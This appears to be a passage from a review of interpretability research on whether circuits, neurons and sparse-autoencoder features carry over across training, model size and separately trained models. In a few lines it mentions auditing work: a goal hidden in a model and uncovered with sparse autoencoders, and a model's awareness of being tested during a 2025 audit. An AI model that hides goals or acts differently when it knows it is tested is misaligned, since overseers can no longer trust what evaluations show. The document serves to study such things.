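*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) made a more systematic comparison. It used the Pythia models because the developers had saved 154 copies of each model at different points in training. An automated search found circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing between two names, choosing the right pronoun, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

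For the names task, the researchers first worked out the circuit in Pythia-160M, then measured how much each step mattered in the larger models. At the last step, for example, they compared the effect of removing the heads they had identified with the effect of removing everything that could affect the output directly. The identified heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and for more than 70% at the last one. These figures stayed fairly stable from when the circuit formed to the end of training. Each type of head also appeared after a similar amount of training in models of different sizes.

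The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Another head, which helped the model count upwards, lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in a different layer took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

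"The same circuit" can therefore mean the same algorithm or the same heads in the same places. The algorithm, in which some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this on and others copy the remaining name, stayed the same from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads did not stay the same even within one model over time, and matching them by position between models barely makes sense. Pythia-160M has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a head in the smaller model has no obvious counterpart in the larger one. A researcher who moves to a larger model can reuse the list of roles but has to find the heads again.

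The types of attention head in the circuit also vary somewhat between models. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, though the circuits in larger models did. Heads that lower the score of a repeated name worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The results fit weak universality, in which different models carry out a shared algorithm with partly different components.

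This is the best evidence here that a mechanism worked out in a small language model can hold in a larger one, but the test was fairly easy. All the Pythia models share a design and training data. The tasks were also so simple that every model except the smallest performed about equally well, so a different method could have helped a larger model only a little. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms. They tested only the behaviour of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, because tracing circuits in them would have taken too much computation. Their results also don't show whether a circuit from a network trained only on modular addition will appear in a language model, since Pythia-160M was trained on the same text as the larger models.

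### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind applied circuit analysis to a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it finds the letter that goes with the right answer once it has identified the answer's text. They did not try to explain how it identifies the right answer.

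Three standard methods worked at this size with little change. The first measures how much each component contributes directly to the scores of the possible answers. The second shows where each head attends. The third, activation patching, replaces a component's activity with its activity on another prompt and measures the effect on the answer. With these methods, the researchers found a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the letter, including a group they called "correct letter" heads.

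Explaining what those heads respond to was harder. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce the information the heads use to a few dimensions without harming performance. Part of this information seemed to represent an item's place in a list, so a head might find the letter for the third answer by looking for the third label. But when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters, an item's place in the list explained only part of what the heads did. The heads must also use something else, which the study did not identify.

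The Chinchilla study therefore shows that methods can transfer to a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. It is weaker evidence that mechanisms transfer, because it did not test a circuit already found in a smaller model. Its partial failure also shows that an explanation that fits the usual form of a task may leave out part of the mechanism, which the ordinary questions alone would not have revealed. Chinchilla is the largest model in any of these circuit studies, though it is well behind today's frontier.

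### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Most circuit searches still stop at about 8 billion parameters, partly because of their cost. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to reduce the cost by using a smaller model to predict which parts of a larger one matter for a task. The method has four steps:

1. An existing technique gives each attention head and MLP layer in the small model an importance score for the task. Llama-3 1B has 528 of these components, so the result is a row of 528 numbers, s.
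2. Multiplying s by a matrix W gives a predicted score for each of the 700 components in Llama-3 3B.
3. A standard function turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1. The method then sets the component's activity in the larger model to m × (activity on the normal prompt) + (1 − m) × (activity on an altered prompt). The altered prompt removes the information that the task depends on.
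4. Training adjusts W until the larger model's output is close to its normal output. A penalty on the average m stops the method from simply keeping every component.

Training W involves running and altering the larger model, so the method still requires access to that model's weights. Once W is trained, a prediction for a new task requires only the small model's scores.

The researchers tried this on three pairs of Llama-3 models and three pairs of Qwen-2.5 models, with six tasks: choosing between two names, addition, subtraction and three sets of multiple-choice questions. To evaluate a prediction, they kept a growing share of the top-ranked components and measured how much of the larger model's performance these recovered. A higher score means that the components recovered more of it over the whole range of circuit sizes. The table gives the best results for one of the multiple-choice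 sets. "Direct" is the score from applying the existing technique to the larger model itself.

| Models | Untrained W | Predicted | Direct | Predicted as share of direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% |
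| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the method works best from Llama-3 1B to 3B, and less well for larger gaps in size and for Qwen-2.5. The table clearly supports the conclusion about Qwen-2.5, where the predictions are not much better than an untrained matrix. The effect of the size gap is less clear. The predicted scores are about the same for all three Llama pairs. The percentage is lower for the 8B model because the direct method does more than twice as well there as on the 3B model, so the 103% for 1B to 3B partly reflects the direct method's poor result on 3B. The percentage is also slightly lower from 3B to 8B than from 1B to 8B, even though the gap is smaller.

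The predictions carried over to new tasks to some extent. When the researchers trained W on five tasks and tested it on the sixth, the average score from Llama-3 1B to 3B was 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the direct method. But the sixth task was sometimes similar to a training task. For instance, when they tested addition, the training tasks included subtraction. Only the names task was not closely related to any of the others, and on that task the prediction scored 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the direct method and 0.25 for an untrained matrix.

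A control experiment gives better evidence that the small model contributes something. Shuffling the importance scores among its components lowered the result on all six tasks, from 0.49 to 0.25 on subtraction. Matching layers by their relative depth in the two models did no better than an untrained matrix, so the useful correspondence does not come from relative depth alone.

The method transfers here, along with information about which components matter. The largest model was Llama-3 8B, which is much smaller than Chinchilla. Both families are language models trained on text, so the results don't extend to algorithmic toy models. The prediction also doesn't cover what the components compute. For the names task, a researcher could use it to identify a set of heads in the larger model, but would still have to find out which of them detect the repeated name and which copy the other one.

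## Superposition, from a toy model to feature dictionaries

MLP layers are harder to divide into parts than attention layers because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition, in which features share a smaller number of dimensions, would explain this, but nobody had a list of a real network's features to check the explanation against.

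Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by inventing the features. Their toy model takes in n numbers, one for each feature, compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. The transpose of W reconstructs the features from that space. The bias b adds a fixed number to each output, and ReLU turns negative outputs into zero.

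The researchers varied two properties of the features. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is absent, in which case its number is 0. Otherwise its number is chosen at random between 0 and 1. Importance, Iᵢ, is the weight of a feature's squared error in the loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features.

Without ReLU, the model simply keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of unequal importance and two dimensions:

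- When all the features were always present, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the model ignored the others.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

### When overlap pays

To see why, suppose the five features are equally important, their directions all have length 1, and there is no bias. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is present with a value of 1, its own output is 1 and each neighbour's output is cos 72°, or 0.31. The other two outputs would be cos 144°, or −0.81, but ReLU sets them to 0. The total squared error is 2 × 0.31², or 0.19. A model that ignores three of the features has a squared error of 1 whenever the feature present is one of those three, so its average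 error over the five is 0.60. The table also gives the average error when two features are present, both with a value of 1.

| Arrangement | One feature present | Two features present |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular, three ignored | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Two opposite pairs, one ignored | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Pentagon | 0.19 | 0.94 |

The pentagon does worse than the pairs when two features are present, because features that point in nearly opposite directions partly cancel. The pentagon is better only if features rarely occur together. Training makes it somewhat better than in the table, because the model learns a negative bias that removes the small signals from neighbouring features, and longer directions to compensate for the bias.

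The point at which overlap starts to help is easy to calculate for two features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present.

- If the model ignores one feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average value. The expected error is p/3 − p²/4.
- If it gives the two features opposite directions, it makes no error when only one is present. When both are present, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected error is p²/3.

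Overlap gives a lower error than ignoring one feature when p, the probability that each feature is present, is below 4/7. If both features are always present, overlap gives an error of 0.33, compared with 0.08 for ignoring one. If each is present 10% of the time, the errors are 0.003 and 0.031. The threshold for p falls to 0.16 if one feature is only a tenth as important as the other.

Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in trained models. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated some of the experiments and got the same basic results, but Redwood also found that the boundaries look quite different with an activation function other than ReLU. The evidence that rare features can share space with little loss is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold.

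The geometry may be even more specific to this model. In a larger experiment, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The fraction is 1/2 for a feature that shares its dimension with an opposite one, 2/3 for a feature in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. The measured values clustered at fractions like these. Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones.

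Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the toy model's geometry would. They listed several observations that fitted the toy model. For example, InceptionV1 has more neurons with mixed responses in its later layers, where features are probably rarer. These observations are weak tests of the model because the researchers already knew most of them when they built it.

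### Recovering the features

Superposition matters for safety because showing that a network has no mechanism for deception, for example, requires a complete list of its features. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models without superposition, recovering the features from ordinary models afterwards, or combining the two. Olah (2023) added in *Interpretability Dreams* that the methods he knew of for automating the analysis with AI would still need a solution to superposition.

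Bricken and colleagues first tried training models without superposition. It didn't work, and they used an even smaller toy model to explain why. Suppose exactly one of four features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each predicts a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gives the right word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise splits the probability equally among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits the probability equally between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though there is no superposition.

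The difference arises because the 2022 toy model minimised squared error, whereas language models learn to assign probabilities to words. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), other researchers have shown that noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can also produce mixed neurons. Mixed neurons are therefore not proof of superposition.

Bricken and colleagues had more success recovering features afterwards, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a model's activity, a, in two steps:

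1. An encoder computes how active each entry in a large dictionary is: f = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b) + c), where Wₑ, b and c are learned numbers.
2. A decoder rebuilds the activity as b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction for entry i.

Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activity, plus a penalty on the total of the fᵢ. The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so the SAE has to rebuild each piece of activity from a few entries. Recovering many numbers from fewer is normally impossible, and is feasible here only if few features are active at once. The toy model uses superposition under the same condition.

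The model was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of those neurons' activity, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They wanted to determine when each feature is active, how it affects the model's output, and how much of the layer the features explain together. Some features were easy to check because they corresponded to specific kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the typical feature was interpretable. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, like test loss for most networks, but found none that satisfied them.

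### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is a long way from a commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model in Anthropic's range at the time. They trained three SAEs on activity from the middle of the model:

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
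| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and those features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity.

Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on activity from text. Another responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, tunnels and wormholes. To check whether features were specific to their supposed subjects, Templeton and colleagues chose four that were easy to describe and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples that activated each one. The examples that produced strong activity all matched the descriptions well. The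 researchers also reported that changing features' activity changed the model's behaviour in related ways.

This shows that a method can transfer from a one-layer model to a commercial one, but the result is still far from the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted for safety. Up to about a third of the variance remained unexplained, and a rare but dangerous feature could easily be in that part. Most of the largest dictionary's entries were also unused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists other known failures of SAEs, such as duplicate features and features that change with the random seed.

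### How much the toy model contributed

The method for recovering features predates the toy model. Elhage and colleagues themselves described recovering features from an ordinary model as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, and researchers had worked on such problems for decades. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to explain how the brain might represent images. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied SAEs to language models at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues, cites their work. It also notes that Yun and colleagues used a similar method on a language model in 2021, a year before the toy model appeared.

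The toy model seems to have persuaded people that the method was worth pursuing. Bricken and colleagues say that other researchers independently began investigating SAEs in response to it, so it influenced at least two groups. It explained why neurons were the wrong units and why a sparse dictionary might find better ones. Toy experiments also contributed to the design, because Bricken and colleagues learned from them that the bias terms made a large difference to how well an SAE worked. Someone would probably have tried large SAEs on language models anyway, but perhaps later and with less effort.

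### DeepMind's disappointing results

Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later regretted its approach to that work. By 2025, the team had tested SAEs on practical tasks, with mostly poor results.

One test involved probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activity to detect things like harmful requests. A probe can do well on its training examples by relying on accidental patterns in them, then fail on a different kind of example. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to be more robust, since the features were supposed to be closer to the concepts the model really uses, but it mostly wasn't. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team also pointed to Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which SAEs did no better than a simpler method at suppressing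 the model's awareness that it was being tested.

These results count against the hope that SAEs would find cleaner versions of concepts than other methods do, which was much of the reason for building SAEs. They do not show that the features are meaningless. A probe trained on all of a model's activity can use information that the SAE fails to capture, so a faithful but incomplete dictionary could do worse than the probe.

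The DeepMind team accepted that scaling had worked in a technical sense, because nothing broke when researchers applied SAEs to frontier models, but it criticized how the field had measured progress. Researchers had mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. A perfect score would have meant a great deal, but nobody knew what a small improvement in an imperfect score meant or how good a score needed to be. Templeton and colleagues had relied on a similar measure while admitting that they had no gold standard. The DeepMind team concluded that it had learned little from the first six months of this work and gave SAEs a lower priority.

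The best reply comes from the same team, which still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and to notice a model planning ahead. When researchers already know what they want to detect, they can collect examples and train a probe directly, so a dictionary adds little. They can't do this for something they don't know to look for, such as the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 6 + 9 feature outside arithmetic, which researchers found with a close relative of the SAE.

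### Testing the toy model on real language models

SAEs assume superposition, so their successes are only indirect evidence for it. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested a numerical prediction instead. They asked whether superposition could explain why language models' loss falls in a regular way as the models get larger. They used nearly the same toy model, but made some features occur more often than others and modified the training rule to control how many features the model represented.

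The model's width, m, is the number of dimensions available, and the toy model behaved in two different ways as m increased:

- With weak superposition, it represents only the most common features, and its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1).
- With strong superposition, it represents all the features, and its loss comes from their overlaps. When many directions share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss, and this holds for a wide range of frequencies.

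In ordinary text, α is close to 1 for tokens, so the loss would fall very slowly with width under weak superposition and as 1/m under strong superposition. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After allowing for a part of the loss that does not depend on size, they found that the rest fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Figures published for the Chinchilla models implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are slightly below 1 but far above what would be expected under weak superposition.

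This is unusually good evidence for a toy model, because the prediction was numerical and could easily have been wrong. However, other explanations could produce a similar exponent. Wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues must assume that the extra layers reduce the loss at a similar rate. They also treat tokens as the features and examine only the matrix that turns a model's final activity into scores for tokens. A language model has to score more than 50,000 tokens using at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap in that matrix is hard to avoid. The test does not cover the abstract features that Templeton and colleagues studied, which are in the middle of the model.

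Liu and colleagues also found that the squared overlaps in this matrix were roughly proportional to 1/m, as the toy model predicts. But random directions have the same average squared overlap, so this result shows that the directions are spread out, but not that training arranged them in any particular way.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that language models arrange features in pentagons and tetrahedra. Even in Liu and colleagues' toy model, differences in feature frequency disturbed the regular arrangement, and common features overlapped less than rare ones. The model also needed the modified training rule to reach strong superposition reliably. Language models reach it without that rule, and the researchers do not know why.

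Real models differ from the toy model more clearly when features are related in meaning. The toy model treats its features as separate items and is trained only to recover them, so it tends to give opposite directions to features that never occur together. A word can't mean both January and February, but Llama-3.1-8B places them next to each other on a circle of months. GPT-J represents numbers on a helix that is useful for addition, which the basic toy model does not have to do. SAEs can miss such arrangements, because a dictionary can list the twelve months as twelve entries without recording that they form a circle. Olah hoped that features would belong to organised families, which would make a list of millions manageable, but researchers would have to find that organisation separately.

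The concept of superposition has transferred better than the details of the toy model. The numerical test covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues expect the relationship to change beyond that because the largest models have grown mainly by adding layers instead of width. Researchers have applied SAEs to larger and more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that 2025 model is behind today's frontier.

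## Neurons and features compared across separately trained models

Findings about one model's dictionary of features carry over to another model only if the two models share features. Researchers have no complete list of the features a language model could have, so they run two models on the same inputs and measure how closely their internal activity agrees. They can compare single neurons, dictionary features or whole layers, and the measured agreement depends heavily on which they choose.

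### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made the most direct comparison. They used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. The copies of each model had the same design and training data and differed only in their seeds, which are the most favourable conditions for finding agreement. They scored each neuron in the first copy as follows:

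1. They recorded the neuron's activity on 100 million tokens, correlated it with the activity of every neuron in another copy, and kept the highest correlation.
2. They did the same after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copy, so that the neuron had only random combinations to match. This gave a baseline.
3. They subtracted the baseline from the first figure and averaged the result over the other four copies. If it exceeded 0.5, they called the neuron universal.

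The baseline matters because two layers can contain the same information even if their neurons do not correspond. A random combination of neurons would then match about as well as a real neuron. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 counts as universal if its baseline is 0.2, but not if its baseline is 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) counted as universal. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but they leave the question open. Pythia-160M doesn't fit that pattern, because it is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium.

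The neurons that passed usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter (18 of the 26 letters had at least one such neuron), and others responded to medical text or to a comma just before the current token.

The models were more alike in the kinds of neuron they contain, and where those neurons occur, than in their individual neurons. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years, become increasingly common. Near the end, neurons that lower the scores of such a group largely replace them. All five copies showed this pattern, and so did five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence for weak universality, including across a 17-fold difference in size, but the match of only 1% to 5% of neurons is evidence against strong universality at the level of single neurons.

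Low correlations between neurons in different models are much weaker evidence against shared features than against shared neurons, because one model may represent a feature with a single neuron while another spreads it over several. A high correlation can also mislead, because two neurons may respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

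*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test on five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed at three thresholds.

| Share of training completed | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 11.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

The choice of threshold affects how many neurons count as universal far more than the stage of training does. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but most were already present at the first checkpoint, so the study does not show when they formed. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% were in the last two layers.

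The ablation result is harder to believe. Setting all the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the other neurons reportedly changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small can make nearly the same predictions with about 5% of its neurons. The paper describes the experiment only briefly, and Gurnee and colleagues had warned that focusing on these few neurons ignores the vast majority of a network's computation. They had also found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, which may explain some of the effect of removing them. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

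### Dictionaries that disagree about the same model

Since neurons are a poor unit for comparing models, the next candidate is the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract. An SAE is also a trained network, so its features may depend on its own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this effect by training several SAEs on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the SAE's seed.

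Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, using an algorithm that makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

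Two SAE dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of features found in only one dictionary. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that other dictionary might never have learned about the citation feature. On average, though, features that recurred in more dictionaries were easier to describe.

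The 30% overlap in Llama depends on how the SAEs were designed and trained. Overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries, with longer training, and with the older SAE design that penalises total activity instead of keeping a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used that older design and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% of features in common.

Both dictionaries described the same network, so all of this disagreement came from the SAEs. If a researcher trains similar SAEs on two different models and finds only 30% of the features in common, that is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. Paulo and Belrose's result is better evidence against treating a dictionary as a list of the features a model really uses than against universality, though it is sometimes cited against the latter. They draw the same conclusion about dictionaries, and regard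 a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that broad groups of related features may be more stable than individual ones.

### Matching the arrangement of features

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, accepted that individual features may differ and asked whether different models arrange their features in similar ways. Their method has four steps:

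1. Run two models on the same text, and pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens have no word in common, and cases where several features share a partner.
3. Compare how the remaining features are arranged in the two models.
4. Repeat the comparison with random pairs as a baseline.

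They used two measures for the third step. One lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and correlates the two lists. The score is high if the distances follow roughly the same pattern in both models, for example if the features for Monday and Tuesday are close together and far from the feature for anger in both. The second, SVCCA, is less strict because it can stretch or shrink directions in each model to find combinations of them that correlate across the two.

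The best-matching layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70 on SVCCA, a similarity measure, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. When compared by distances, they scored only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. A late layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.3 on SVCCA. Groups of features on one subject often matched well. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 and 32 country features scored 0.72. Between two Gemma models, however, the score for country features was not clearly better than chance.

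These scores describe only the pairs that survived the second step, usually about 20% of all pairs and 7% for Llama. Since that step removes pairs that look unrelated, the method can show that two models have a similarly arranged subset of features, but not how much of the models that subset covers. The models in each pair came from the same family, because the method requires that both divide text into the same tokens. Lan and colleagues call the features "weakly universal", which seems about right.

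### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can also compare whole layers without identifying any features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) claims that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. On this view, a photograph and a sentence are partial records of the same world, and as models improve, their representations reflect that world more and the type of training data less.

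*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which Huh and colleagues checked whether two models place the same items close together. For example, a vision model might place a photograph of a dog near one of a wolf and far from one of a bridge. A language model matches it if it arranges the three captions in the same way. The two models need not share any neurons or features, or even have the same number of dimensions. Huh and colleagues reported that vision and language models matched more closely as they became larger and better trained.

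If this hypothesis is right, differences between models should shrink as they improve, which is encouraging for anyone hoping that findings will carry over to frontier models. Toy models could still be a poor guide, however, because the hypothesis predicts the least agreement among small models.

According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) objects that part of the apparent agreement may reflect a growing number of accidental correlations. Size alone can have this effect on a simpler measure, the share of variance that a linear formula explains. If each of 100 photographs is represented by 10 random numbers, the best linear formula based on those numbers will explain about 10% of the variance in any unrelated quantity. With 50 random numbers per photograph, it will explain about half. A similarity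 score that rises with model size therefore means little unless researchers also know how much it would rise by chance. Gurnee and colleagues used mixed neurons, and Lan and colleagues used random pairs, to make this comparison with chance.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* judges results from similarity measures to be fragile, citing Gröger and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Koepke and colleagues. The survey's definitions of universality differ slightly from those used here. Its strong universality requires representations to converge on a common form, while its weak universality requires only algorithms to converge. Similarity scores are the main evidence for strong universality in the survey's sense. The definition used here also requires the same circuits, which the Platonic hypothesis does not address, so even a reliable measurement of similarity would support only part of it.

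Philosophers' objections concern what the agreement would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data but rejects the Platonic reading. Huh and colleagues' underlying reality consists of events, and representations cannot converge to events because events are not representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises an older difficulty, the disjunction problem. If dogs and foxes seen at dusk both produce the same internal state, correlation alone cannot determine whether that state represents dogs, with occasional mistakes, or "dog or fox at dusk". This question remains open for two models even if they agree perfectly on which items are similar. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task, which is close to what circuit researchers try to do.

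### Agreement up to a rotation

Two models could also have the same features but store them in different coordinates. A rotation turns every direction together and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. If someone rotated the activity passed between a model's layers and adjusted the weights to match, the model could give exactly the same outputs, yet its individual directions would have almost nothing in common with the original's. Such a difference should not count against strong universality.

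McCann (2026), an independent researcher, proposes in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that this is roughly how models with different seeds differ. McCann tested the idea on a two-layer toy model with about 104,000 parameters, which had learned to track nested brackets, and on nine copies of Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one copy of Pythia failed on the others. In most layers, it reconstructed their activity less accurately than always guessing the average would. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best lined up two copies' activity. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

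The rotations also looked random. The distance between a rotation R in d dimensions and no rotation is √(2d − 2 tr R), where tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, that sum is close to zero, so with Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1024, or 32. The average measured distance was 31.99.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features themselves agree. On the toy model, random noise with the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as the real activity scored 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as high as the rotated activity. A more direct check is whether a given feature is active at the same moments in both copies. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two copies from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. This is a clear improvement, but much of the difference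 between the copies remains.

Second, McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy and found that their decoder directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. This is puzzling because, if the copies' activity differs by a random rotation, the decoders that rebuild it should differ by the same rotation. In 512 dimensions, the best match among several thousand unrelated directions would have a similarity of only about 0.2. McCann says that the encoders read from a rotated frame while the decoders align, but this does not explain why the decoders are not rotated too. One possible cause is that the SAEs all started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that the SAEs in a public DeepMind collection had done so, and suspected that this had inflated the similarity in another group's comparison.

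The fitting method carried over from a toy model to Pythia-70m, a language model nearly 700 times larger. But that model is still tiny by current standards, and McCann leaves open whether the method works on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### Similar representations and different circuits

McCann's toy experiment also shows that models with closely matching representations can have circuits that match much less well. Four copies of the bracket model gave nearly the same outputs as the original, and a rotation lined up their activity almost perfectly. McCann then measured how much the original's loss rose when he ablated each of ten components, and used this to predict the effects in the copies. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, far below his passing threshold of 0.99. He had first tried to match the copies' components to the original's,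 and an imperfect match may account for part of the gap.

Such a gap is possible because a representation is what a layer contains, while a circuit is how the network produces and uses it. If one model added by combining angles and another used a memorised table, but both represented numbers on the same helix, comparing their layers could not tell them apart. In a real example of this problem, Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but does not use the circle to add months.

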